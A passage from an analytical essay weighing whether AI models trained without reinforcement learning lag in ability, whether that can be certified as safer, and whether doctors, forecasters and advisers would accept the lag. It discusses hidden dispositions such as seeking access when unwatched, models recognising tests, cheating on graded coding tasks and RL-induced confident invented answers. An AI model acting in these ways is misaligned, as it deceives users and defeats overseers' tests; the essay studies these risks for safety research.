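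Two Epoch researchers, whose data Ord used, had credited RL with about half of the gain after comparing the older model with the newer one, whose reasoning was switched off. But the newer model still wrote about twice as much, so the half they credited to RL included some of the gain from writing more.

A non-RL tier could lose the gains in both columns of Ord's split, not only the four to nine points in one of them. In his account, RL also taught the model to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. Without RL or some substitute for it, a model told to write 30 times as much might mostly repeat itself or drift off topic.

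### What more RL buys

Ord also estimated how quickly the gains from RL shrink. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as reasoning to improve the score equally, so 10,000 times as much RL gives about the same gain as 100 times as much reasoning.

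The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times as much RL. On the later curve for o3, which rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, it would take about 7,400 times as much. These returns are poor, but they were still worthwhile while RL was tiny, because a tenfold increase might raise the total cost of training by only 10%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

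Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve, but questions the 10,000 figure. Ord read his slopes from a few points on company charts, and better RL methods can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, one method's slope was more than twice another's. Epoch also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL cost so little. It adds that RL lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of reasoning.

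Epoch's other objection is that long reasoning gets cheaper over time. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen roughly threefold. Epoch estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models.

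The 10,000 figure is too unreliable to forecast how far a tier would fall behind. Ord's narrower finding, that most of the first jump came with longer reasoning, is better supported, and Epoch accepts its core. This finding also matters more for the tier, because a model might learn to reason at length by copying examples, without reinforcement learning.

### Comparing models on the same tests

Olmo 3 comes close to a clean experiment on the effect of RL. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the base model, the versions tuned on examples and then on preferences, and the RL-trained version, and they saw gains at each stage of the reasoning model's tuning. According to Morrison and colleagues, RL improved on the preference-tuned version by 8–13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5–6 points on tests of complex reasoning. Extra RL later produced a stronger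 version, Olmo 3.1. The last 8% of the hours therefore improved the model, but it was already much better than the base model after the earlier stages.

Even the base model had seen some reasoning transcripts, because the team mixed instructions and examples of step-by-step thinking into the late part of pretraining. In a trial that kept the number of tokens the same, adding this material raised the average score on a group of mathematics tests from 43.1 to 48.7.

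Ettinger and colleagues also tested other developers' models. Three of these, together with Olmo 3.1, show how far tuning on examples can go. All four have about 32 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 is an ordinary chat model, tuned on examples and preferences. DeepSeek started from the same pretrained Qwen 2.5 and tuned it on reasoning transcripts written by R1, a much larger model trained with RL, but did no RL on the smaller model. Qwen 3 and Olmo 3.1 Think were trained with outcome-based RL.

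| Test | Qwen 2.5 (chat) | DeepSeek (copied reasoning) | Qwen 3 (RL) | Olmo 3.1 Think (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 13.4 | 56.3 | 70.9 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 24.1 | 69.4 | 88.3 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 | 90.2 | 83.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44.6 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 57.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
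| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | 28.0 | 26.7 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 | 37.3 | 68.1 |

The gap depends heavily on the task. On competition mathematics, the RL-trained models score five to six times as high as the ordinary chat model. They lead by two to four points on exam questions and by about three on obscure facts. A user who mostly wants information looked up or explained might notice little lag. The gap measured on mathematics may not hold in medicine or forecasting.

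Copying transcripts closed about three-quarters of the gap in mathematics. Qwen 3 scored 57.5 points higher than Qwen 2.5 on AIME 2025, and the DeepSeek model gained 42.9 of those points without RL. The remaining quarter reflects Qwen 3's newer pretraining as well as its RL. Copying made the model worse at following precise instructions, whereas Olmo improved greatly with RL that trained this skill.

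The DeepSeek model meets the literal definition of the non-RL tier, but its best results depend on transcripts from an RL-trained model. If the tier allows such data, models in it may lag only modestly. Otherwise, the Qwen 2.5 column is a better guide to the gap, unless someone pays people to write long worked solutions by hand.

### One gap converted into years

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 128.8, o1 scores 142.7 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Kourabi and Patel say that all three share one base model. If so, the differences come from RL, longer reasoning and other work done after pretraining.

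GPT-4o scored 13.9 points below o1 on the index. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so GPT-4o was about one year of progress behind. It scored 21.2 points below GPT-5, or a year and a half of progress at the same rate. If Ord's shares applied to the index, RL at equal length would explain one to five of the 13.9 points, or one to four months of progress. They may not apply, since he derived them from another company's models and from three tests.

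GPT-4o is also an imperfect stand-in for a model without RL. It had preference tuning, which the strict definition excludes, and a model without that tuning might do worse on tests that require following instructions. o1 also reasons for much longer than GPT-4o, so the one-year lag reflects the combined effect of RL and longer reasoning. The claim that the models share a base comes from the analysts, who also say that OpenAI feeds data from its RL programs back into a late stage of pretraining, so GPT-5 may not have started from quite the same model as GPT-4o. Finally, the rate of 14 points a year comes from a period when developers were scaling up RL. If progress slowed, the same 13.9-point gap would equal a longer lag.

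A year is best read as a rough average of the initial gap in general ability, which is large on some tasks and almost absent on others.

### Frozen and maintained tiers

A model that starts a year behind could stay a year behind or fall further back without limit, depending on whether and how it is updated after its first release. In a frozen tier, people keep using the same model. In a maintained tier, the developer keeps replacing it with newer non-RL models, whose parameters stay fixed while in use. Suppose the tier starts 14 points behind the frontier (the best model available), the frontier gains 14 points a year, and the tier can't copy u points of that yearly gain. After t years, the gap is 14 + ut points. A frozen tier copies none of the gain, so u is 14 and the gap grows by 14 points a year. If a maintained tier can copy all of it, u is zero and the gap stays at 14 points.

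| Years after release | Frozen tier | Maintained, copies half the progress | Maintained, copies all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year behind | 1 year behind | 1 year behind |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |

The value of u is disputed. Kourabi and Patel say that for 18 months all of OpenAI's gains came from work after pretraining, mainly RL. If so, a tier built on the same base without RL would have gained almost nothing in that time, however well its developer maintained it. But they also credit Google, Anthropic and xAI with significant gains from larger pretraining, which could improve a tier without RL too if its developer could afford it. If Ord is right that cheap growth in RL is ending, u should shrink, though Epoch's reply gives some reason to doubt that.

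Better pretraining may also help models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) more than models without it. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor's model did better after RL when its pretraining had been better. Each new round of pretraining would then improve both kinds of model, but the RL-trained ones would also gain more from RL.

The developer of a maintained tier would also be tempted to copy from models trained with RL. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI developers and at companies that build training tasks, report that developers use successful RL attempts as examples for ordinary tuning. One founder told them that trailing developers were more interested in tuning on examples than in RL, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Tuning on these examples would keep the tier close to the frontier, but its training data would carry the results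 of RL.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Open-weight models also use reinforcement learning, so models trained without it would probably trail by more on such tasks.

When Perseverance landed, its RAD750 processor had a 23-year lag. Hardening accounted for four of those years, and NASA's continued use of the same processor for the other 19. A maintained tier would have only the initial delay, which would be one year instead of four. A frozen tier would also fall further behind each year it stayed in use, so one that started a year behind would take 22 more years to match the rover's lag.

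A frozen model would fall behind in performance much faster than older certified hardware does. The rover's phone-type chip runs about 45 times as many clock cycles per second as the RAD750. If the cost of a given AI ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, a frozen model would be 45 times as expensive as the best alternative of equal ability in about two years. The comparison is loose because cost and clock speed measure different things. Still, a model kept for as long as an airliner's flight computer would fall much further behind than that computer does, unless AI progress slows a great deal. A maintained tier would avoid most of that gap but would require paying for new models repeatedly.

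## Whether leaving out reinforcement learning can be certified as a safety property

A buyer who chose a non-RL model today would give up roughly a year of general ability, and much more in mathematics, in return for a statement from the developer about how it trained the model. Aviation certificates cover whether a system does what its requirements describe, for example, whether the spoilers open only when the pilot has armed them and a wheel is on the ground. "Trained without outcome-based RL" doesn't specify anything the model will or won't do, so a model could fit that description and still recommend a fatal dose.

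### When facts about manufacture are evidence

Regulators accept facts about how a product was made as evidence of its safety. Most of DO-178C concerns what the developers did, such as who reviewed the code and how they wrote the tests. These facts are relevant to the program's behavior because each practice checks the program against a written requirement, so skipping one leaves a particular kind of mistake uncaught. Recent airliners have also mostly been as safe as claimed. EASA's learning assurance extends this approach to a neural network's data and training, though developers must still test the finished model.

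With hardened chips, manufacture can support a safety claim in another way. If the maker has blocked the path that latch-up needs, engineers can rely on this because they understand how latch-up works.

Leaving out reinforcement learning (RL) could work like the blocked path if RL were the main way dangerous goals get into a model. It could work like DO-178C if many non-RL models had a good record in use, but nobody has collected such a record.

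Evidence about how a model was trained matters most for faults that tests can't reveal. Suppose a model might have a disposition that appears only in situations testers never create, such as seeking access to other systems once nobody is watching. More tests don't change the estimated probability of this, because models with and without the disposition give the same results, but facts about training might. If the probability is 5% for RL-trained models and 1% for non-RL models, choosing the non-RL model removes four-fifths of the hidden risk. If the figures are 5% and 4.5%, the buyer gives up a year of progress to remove only a tenth of it. Nobody has measured either probability, so people argue about them by reasoning from how training works.

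### The argument that RL makes the difference

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* predicts that leaving out RL would make a large difference to safety, mainly because RL rewards planning. It distinguishes strategic lies, which serve a goal beyond the next few tokens, from the naive falsehoods that chatbots often produce. Its author had seen no evidence of strategic lies in language models. One commenter agreed that RL was bad because it makes models capable faster, but saw no theoretical reason to call it worse "beyond 'it works better'". If the commenter is right, leaving out RL improves safety only by making models less capable, and a regulator could limit measured capability directly.

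Researchers at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, give a more detailed account of agency in *The Scientist AI*. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness (the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others) and intelligence (the ability to learn and reason). They expect that removing any one pillar would substantially reduce the risk, so they want to keep intelligence and limit the other two.

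In their account, an ordinarily trained classifier has no goal, but it gains a preference if its developer gives one answer double weight. Suppose half of all scans similar to a patient's show a tumor, and the classifier estimates the probability q that the patient's scan does. Ordinary training maximizes 0.5 × log q + 0.5 × log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. With double weight on "tumor", training maximizes log q + 0.5 × log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 2/3. The developer has introduced a preference without RL, and the classifier now overstates the risk, perhaps for a good reason.

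Fornasiere and colleagues also say that a model that only predicts human text isn't goal-directed, but that surrounding software, instruction tuning or RL can easily make it so. The non-RL tier allows instruction tuning because it is a form of tuning on examples. On LawZero's account, a model that meets the tier's definition could therefore still acquire goals in training.

### LawZero's proof and what it covers

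Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into a formal argument about a planned system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Their main condition, *consequence invariance*, is that training must never favor one version of the predictor over another because of what happens after people use its answers.

The argument groups all possible predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, that probability is at most one in a million.

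Those two figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many wrong answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needs 20 safety checks to go wrong, and each goes wrong by accident one time in ten, the probability that all 20 do is 10⁻²⁰. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a single cause inside the model, such as a learned habit of excusing one kind of harm, could produce all 20 at once, much as a shared software fault can stop all four channels of a reactor's protection system. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever the cause, such a pattern is rare among predictors with the same training score, and that training has no signal that would lead towards it. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

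Pretraining on a fixed body of text meets much of the condition, so the proof partly supports the non-RL tier. But the proof also requires training data that marks who claimed what, so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for preparing such data but don't provide a finished algorithm.

Consequence invariance is also stricter than "no RL". It rules out RLHF, which the essay would allow, and even choosing between versions of a model by how they performed after release. A developer of a maintained tier who released three versions and kept the one whose advice worked out best would break the condition without using RL.

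LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers hidden goals that develop inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. In a hospital, honest mistakes might account for most of the risk.

### How goals get in without RL

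People write with purposes, so a model that predicts their text well also predicts how they pursue those purposes. If a base model continues the diary of an embezzler who expects auditors on Monday, a good prediction may include a plan to hide the money. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a text predictor often behaves like an agent through imitation, especially when the prompt sets a goal. Bengio and colleagues add that such models may pick up human drives, including self-preservation.

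People can also use software to add the agency a model lacks. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, an earlier post by the essay's author, argued that language models were less prone to develop agency than systems trained with open-ended RL. A later review judged this somewhat wrong, because people had deliberately built structures around the models that made them agents. The reviewer still thought language models could be a safe foundation for non-agentic AI.

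A reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought that LawZero's researchers drew the line between agents and non-agents too sharply. A model that rates chess moves is a classifier. If a programmer adds a line of code that plays the top-rated move, the same model can play chess. A certificate that covered only the model would still be valid after that change.

A model can also acquire the effects of RL through its training data. The DeepSeek model that learned from transcripts by R1, an RL-trained model, closed about three-quarters of the gap in competition mathematics without undergoing RL itself. Such a model probably picks up habits as well as ability, because it learns to reproduce the whole transcript, not only the correct steps. For example, it could learn persistence from a transcript in which R1 fails, changes its approach and tries again.

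It is less clear whether dangerous habits transfer in this way. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that models trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly in unrelated settings, which makes such transfer more plausible. A developer who removed every openly deceptive transcript could therefore still miss a smaller fault with wide effects.

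Web text is harder to keep free of RL-trained models' output than a tuning set is. Suppose a developer collects 10 trillion tokens and 1% of them came from RL-trained models. A filter that catches 95% of that material still lets through 5 billion tokens, equal to 500,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. They would make up only one token in 2,000, so their effect might be small, but nobody could assume it was zero.

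Training only on text written before 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, would exclude nearly all such material. But the resulting model would have no information about later drugs, laws or events unless the developer added it from vetted sources. That gap would conflict with the purpose of a maintained tier.

### What training experiments have found

Google DeepMind has run something close to a direct test of a non-RL tier. Its researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and tuned them on Gemini's usual mixture of examples, with no further training. They then compared these models with the released versions, which had gone through the rest of Gemini's training, including RL.

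Some tests gave the model a dilemma in a single prompt, and an automated grader judged whether it made the wrong choice and whether it realized it was being tested. Other tests measured how often the model answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones that looked harmful. In a coding test, the model had to solve a problem efficiently, timed by a script it couldn't edit, and the grader counted how often it cheated. The researchers also ran 50,000 anonymized user prompts through the models.

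In these tests, the models without RL behaved much like the released ones, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and tuning on examples, but warned that this might not hold for other developers' models or later versions of Gemini.

If RL barely changed how often Gemini cheats or chooses badly, leaving it out would not have made Gemini noticeably safer on these measures. The study is weaker evidence about planning over many steps, the essay's main worry, because many of its tests were short. It could also miss a rare difference, since even zero failures on 50,000 prompts would rule out, with 99% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 11,000. And if Gemini's tuning examples or pretraining text included answers from earlier RL-trained models, the versions without RL would have learned from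 RL indirectly.

Jagadeesh and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested whether RL can make a model behave better. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and mixed a small share of them into an otherwise standard RL run. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing for RL. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, cheating and harmful advice. If the benchmarks were independent and each model were equally likely to do better on each one, a result that good would occur less than once in a million tries, but many of the benchmarks probably measure similar things. Training on only the conversations about health also improved behavior outside health.

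Both models in that comparison had gone through RL, so it shows only that the behavior RL rewards makes a difference. In another test, the researchers tuned two models on inaccurate medical advice, one that had gone through RL for good behavior and one that had gone through no RL. The model without RL became much worse on health questions and on unrelated tests of good behavior. The RL-trained model declined somewhat less on health questions and far less on the unrelated tests.

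OpenAI sells RL-trained models, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say they haven't yet separated the effect of the beneficial traits from the effect of ordinary RL. Still, the result raises a concern about a non-RL tier, because its developer would tune models on examples, and a bad batch might damage them more than it would an RL-trained model. Banning all RL would also ban a training method that may make models harder to corrupt.

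A rule that allowed a little RL would have problems too. During RL, developers often penalize the model for moving away from the original text model's predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent when the original model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy.

A harmful action could carry only a small penalty. If the agent always takes an action to which the original model gave probability p, the penalty is −ln p. If p is 1 in 1,000, the penalty is about 6.9. Spread over a task of 1,000 steps, that is less than 0.01 per step, which a modest reward could outweigh. A predictor that is properly uncertain about an unfamiliar situation will give some probability to many odd actions, so an agent may have many low-penalty actions to choose from. The theory therefore supports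 banning outcome-based RL completely over allowing small amounts. Bengio co-authored both this paper and LawZero's proof, so the two aren't fully independent.

### Counting a language model's failures

A tester could try to avoid the dispute about training by measuring behavior directly. To claim with 99% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about 4.6 million trials without a failure. Even that target would allow a service with 10 million conversations a day to average up to ten failures daily.

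Running the trials would be affordable. At 2,000 tokens each, they would use 9.2 billion tokens, which would cost $92,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Judging the answers would cost much more. If an expert needed five minutes for each answer, the work would take about 383,000 hours, or nearly 200 people working for a year.

An automated grader could do most of the judging. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, experts would have to check about 4,600 answers, which would take under 400 hours. If it missed one failure in ten at random, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 1 to about 1.1 in a million. But if it always missed one kind of error, such as an invented drug interaction, even 4.6 million trials with no detected failures would set no limit on how often that error occurs.

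Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. An answer about chest pain might be wrong, correct but too hesitant, or right for most patients and dangerous for one with a condition nobody mentioned. If doctors disagreed about only one answer in 10,000, disputed answers would be 100 times as common as the one-in-a-million failures the test was meant to rule out. The failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per step or per task. If an agent takes 100 steps per task, and each step independently fails once in a million times, about one task in 10,000 fails.

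The operating environment is probably the hardest part to specify. Test prompts have to come from the same mix as real use, and repeating them doesn't help much. A tester who ran 4,600 prompts 1,000 times each would have 4.6 million trials but only 4,600 situations. If none failed, the tester could conclude with 99% confidence only that fewer than about one prompt in 1,000 reliably causes a failure. Real users also bring up new subjects, and some deliberately try to make the model fail.

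A model may be able to tell that it isn't in ordinary use. Researchers at LawZero disturbed several models by masking some of their internal signals or adding random noise to them. Developers have used masking during training, while noise is sometimes present in ordinary use. The models could detect which sentence the researchers had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart. The researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to recognize training. These results are a reason to make tests as much like real use as possible, though they don't show that any model behaves better when someone is checking.

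Testing is much more practical when a model does a narrow job. If a model only turns patients' spoken blood sugar readings into numbers, a failure is a wrong number, and testers can collect recordings with many accents and kinds of background noise. The safety case could then rest mostly on test results, and it would matter little whether the developer had used RL. Tests show less about a general assistant, so a buyer would have to rely more on how the developer trained it, and the evidence that leaving out RL makes a model safer is still limited.

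### What an auditor could check today

An auditor could start by checking the training records for any step that scores the model's answers and uses the scores to change the model, filter its tuning examples or choose which version to release. Anyone can inspect Olmo 3's data and code, but most commercial developers would have to grant the auditor access.

Comparing the training logs with the computing the developer paid for could expose an unlogged run. RL for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took nearly 100,000 GPU hours, which would be hard to overlook. But experiments and failed runs also use a great deal of computing, so a dishonest developer could record RL as an experiment. It could also rent chips under another company's name. Testing the finished model wouldn't necessarily reveal the RL, because a model that has only copied transcripts can reason in much the same style.

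To check the tuning data, the auditor could ask who or what wrote each example and examine a sample. If 1% of the examples came from an undeclared RL-trained model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognize it. Pretraining data is too large for this to work well, so the auditor would have to rely on the dates and sources of the files. These are good evidence that an archive from 2020 contains little text from RL-trained models, but poor evidence of this for last month's web pages.

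The auditor could also test the model for agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions of agency, separate from intelligence, as a starting point. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, independent operation is how much it does without human oversight, and goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles. To test goal persistence, the auditor could withdraw a permission halfway through 1,000 tasks and count how often the model looks for a way around the restriction instead of reporting it.

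A regulator could turn such a test into a requirement like those in aviation, for example that a model must stop and report when it loses a permission. Testers could check this whether or not the model was trained with RL. The absence of RL would then be supporting evidence, as a simple design is for a reactor's safety system.

The auditor would still lack a measured link between the training method and the hidden risk h. Measuring it requires a sample of models, because researchers can learn little from millions of one model's answers about the others that the same method would produce. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one non-RL model in 100 has a dangerous hidden disposition, they would need a reliable way to recognize such a disposition and about 300 independently trained models, none of which had it. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about a million GPU hours, so 300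 models of that size would take about 300 million. Smaller models would take far fewer, but the results might not apply to larger ones. Google DeepMind's comparison covered two models. For now, an auditor with full access could probably certify that an honest developer had left out RL, but not how much safer this had made the model.

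## Whether users of high-stakes advice would accept the lag

Certifying that a model was trained without RL would matter only if somebody wanted to use it. The most likely users are people for whom a wrong answer has serious consequences, such as doctors, scientists, forecasters and government advisers. Airlines, reactor operators and NASA accept older technology under four conditions, and high-stakes advice meets few of them.

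### Four conditions for accepting old technology

Old technology is easiest to accept when the task is fixed and the old product does all of it. An airliner's spoilers have to open after landing, and a faster computer wouldn't open them any better. By contrast, a chemist would always prefer a better synthesis route. A more accurate forecast is also nearly always worth having, even though its form, a probability, is fixed. Medicine has both fixed tasks, such as turning a spoken blood sugar reading into a number, and open-ended ones, such as working out why a patient is tired.

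Users would also accept the lag more readily if the law bound every competitor. When regulators ordered airlines to remove the L104 software, no airline could gain by keeping it. A laboratory that gave up a year of AI progress would lose discoveries to laboratories that didn't, and a trading firm would lose money. Medicine comes closest to this condition, because a health regulator could impose one rule on every hospital in a country. Government advisers are probably the furthest from it, because their rivals include other governments.

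People tolerate old equipment more readily when its failures are visible and the user or maker bears the consequences. Two crashes grounded the 737 MAX and cost Boeing billions, but bad advice is harder to spot. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 attempts by leading models to forecast 30 open questions. Attempts with a detected error in research or reasoning predicted the outcome correctly about as often as those without one. In medicine, the adviser often does harm by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases that generalist doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 altered versions. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A patient may never learn that somebody should have ordered a test, even though the patient bears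 most of the consequences.

Finally, an operator can accept old technology if more capability would add little safety. Limerick's analog controls already worked well, so the main argument for digital ones was cost. This condition is the hardest to meet for advice.

### The lag as a safety cost

The strongest objection to a non-RL tier for advice is that weaker models make more mistakes, so choosing one for safety could hurt people. In tests by Wu and colleagues, following a model's recommendations risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. A hospital that switched from the best model to the worst would add about 217 such cases per 1,000. A year's lag should add far fewer, because the range includes weak and old models, and the study doesn't sort models by whether they had RL. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model might help a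 clinic with no specialist to ask.

For forecasting, the cost of a lag is easier to estimate. Researchers usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is P and the forecast is p, the average score is

(p − P)² + P(1 − P)

The second term is chance, which no forecaster can remove. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, the best models' Brier scores improved by about 0.016 a year, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. A forecaster whose probabilities were about 13 percentage points off on every question would score worse than a perfect forecaster by the same amount.

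In October 2025, the best model on that leaderboard was GPT-4.5, at 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. OpenAI had presented GPT-4.5 as a result of larger pretraining and not as a reasoning model, so it is probably the closest model there to one without RL, though it did have preference tuning. But its high rank came partly from copying the prediction-market prices that the benchmark gave it for some questions. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On questions built from data series, the RL-trained o3 led.

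How much a lag matters therefore depends on whether a market has already priced the question. Without market prices or tools, the models' scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice the overall rate. When models can see a price, a stronger one seems to add little. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint that a forecasting group published itself, found that leading models added almost nothing to the forecast implied by the price in a busy market, and no more in 2026 than in 2024. A trader in such a market could use an old model or none at all, but a minister asking how a new tax will affect rents usually has no market price to consult.

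By July 2026, the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, which makes the comparison less reliable. The leading entries also use software that searches for news and combines several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays an estimate by the forecasting site Metaculus that such software improves forecasts as much as nine months of model progress. A non-RL tier could use it to make up most of a one-year lag, but its rivals would use it too.

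### Scores before and after RL

Several recent experiments trained one model in stages and tested it after each stage. In the table, lower is better for the first three rows and higher is better for the last two.

| Test | Starting model | After tuning on examples | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, Brier score (Chai and colleagues) | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.151 or 0.176 |
| Polymarket questions, Brier score (Chai and colleagues) | 0.221 | 0.162 | 0.147 or 0.160 |
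| Polymarket questions, calibration error (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*) | 0.185 | not used | 0.128 |
| Stock returns, score out of 100 (Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*) | 27.4 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| HealthBench-Hard, medical questions (*ConRub-Med* (2026)) | about 6.3 | – | 39.0 |

RL helped in every row. But the starting models were Qwen models, and their developers had already used RL on at least some of them. So the table shows how much extra RL for one task adds, not the full difference between a model trained without RL and an ordinary one.

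Each row has two figures because Chai and colleagues used two RL algorithms. The better one improved the ForecastBench score by 0.041, equal to more than two years of progress at the benchmark's usual rate, although the two scores aren't calculated in quite the same way. On a third benchmark, FutureX, that model got 81% of answers exactly right both before and after RL. The reward came from another language model, which graded the research and reasoning without knowing the outcome. Because this is RL but not outcome-based, a strict non-RL tier would exclude it, while a looser one could allow it.

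In the stock experiment, tuning on examples accounted for about 70% of the gain, but the model that wrote the examples had access to each stock's later price movement, so outcomes had entered the training data. For a smaller model, examples written without that information raised the score from 24.0 to 32.1, compared with 40.7 for examples written with it. Guo and colleagues had also kept only tasks where the evidence at the time pointed towards what later happened. On all 412 candidate tasks from the latest period, the larger model's score fell from 54 to 35, and the smaller model did worse than a simple rule that follows recent price trends.

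Afifi and colleagues report that their small RL-trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 on questions where it couldn't see the market price, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both models.

The medical evidence is thinner. The large gain in *ConRub-Med* came from a model with 4 billion parameters. It was trained on answers graded against written criteria, much as HealthBench grades them, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying graders. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models matched clinicians on basic triage decisions, such as whether a patient needs a visit, but they often made more errors when details of the presentation changed. Qwen 2.5 sometimes did more harm by wrongly recommending or withholding care. DeepSeek-R1-32B, apparently the Qwen model trained on R1's transcripts, both gave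 harmful advice and recommended unnecessary care in several conditions. Training on a reasoning model's transcripts closed most of the gap in mathematics, but it didn't clearly make triage safer.

### Confidence and invented answers

Users can protect themselves from a mistake if the model marks the answer as uncertain. A *calibrated* model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration is the best argument that a non-RL tier is better, and not only safer in theory.

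*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence by asking it each question many times and taking the share of the most common answer. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, because a systematic bias in confidence makes a model predict text slightly worse, so pretraining tends to remove it. RL instruction tuning broke this calibration, and so did asking a pretrained model to reason step by step. A non-RL model would therefore risk losing its good calibration if it reasoned at length to catch up with stronger models.

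The problem with RL lies largely in the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard RL could cut a model's refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%, and the model confidently made up answers instead. This is a serious fault for a scientist or a doctor, but it was easy to fix. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals.

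A reward based on the Brier score removes the incentive to bluff, because the formula above is lowest when p equals P. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained with such a reward had a lower Brier score and calibration error than its starting model on 965 new questions. Too much outcome training can still push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). In medicine, *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that RL with a reward for factual accuracy reduced invented claims without weakening the model's reasoning, but this is the developer's account of its own product.

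The closest evidence on policy advice is *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which compared models' confidence with experts' confidence on statements about climate science and health. Reasoning models scored best overall, but letting them reason for longer made them overconfident. An adviser would probably learn more from a model's measured calibration than from whether it was trained with RL.

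### A rule for choosing

Suppose the old model makes a serious error in a share e0 of consultations and the new one in a share e1, and each error costs L. Let C be the cost of an episode in which a model does harm by pursuing a goal of its own, and let q be the extra chance of such an episode per consultation with the new model. The old model is better when

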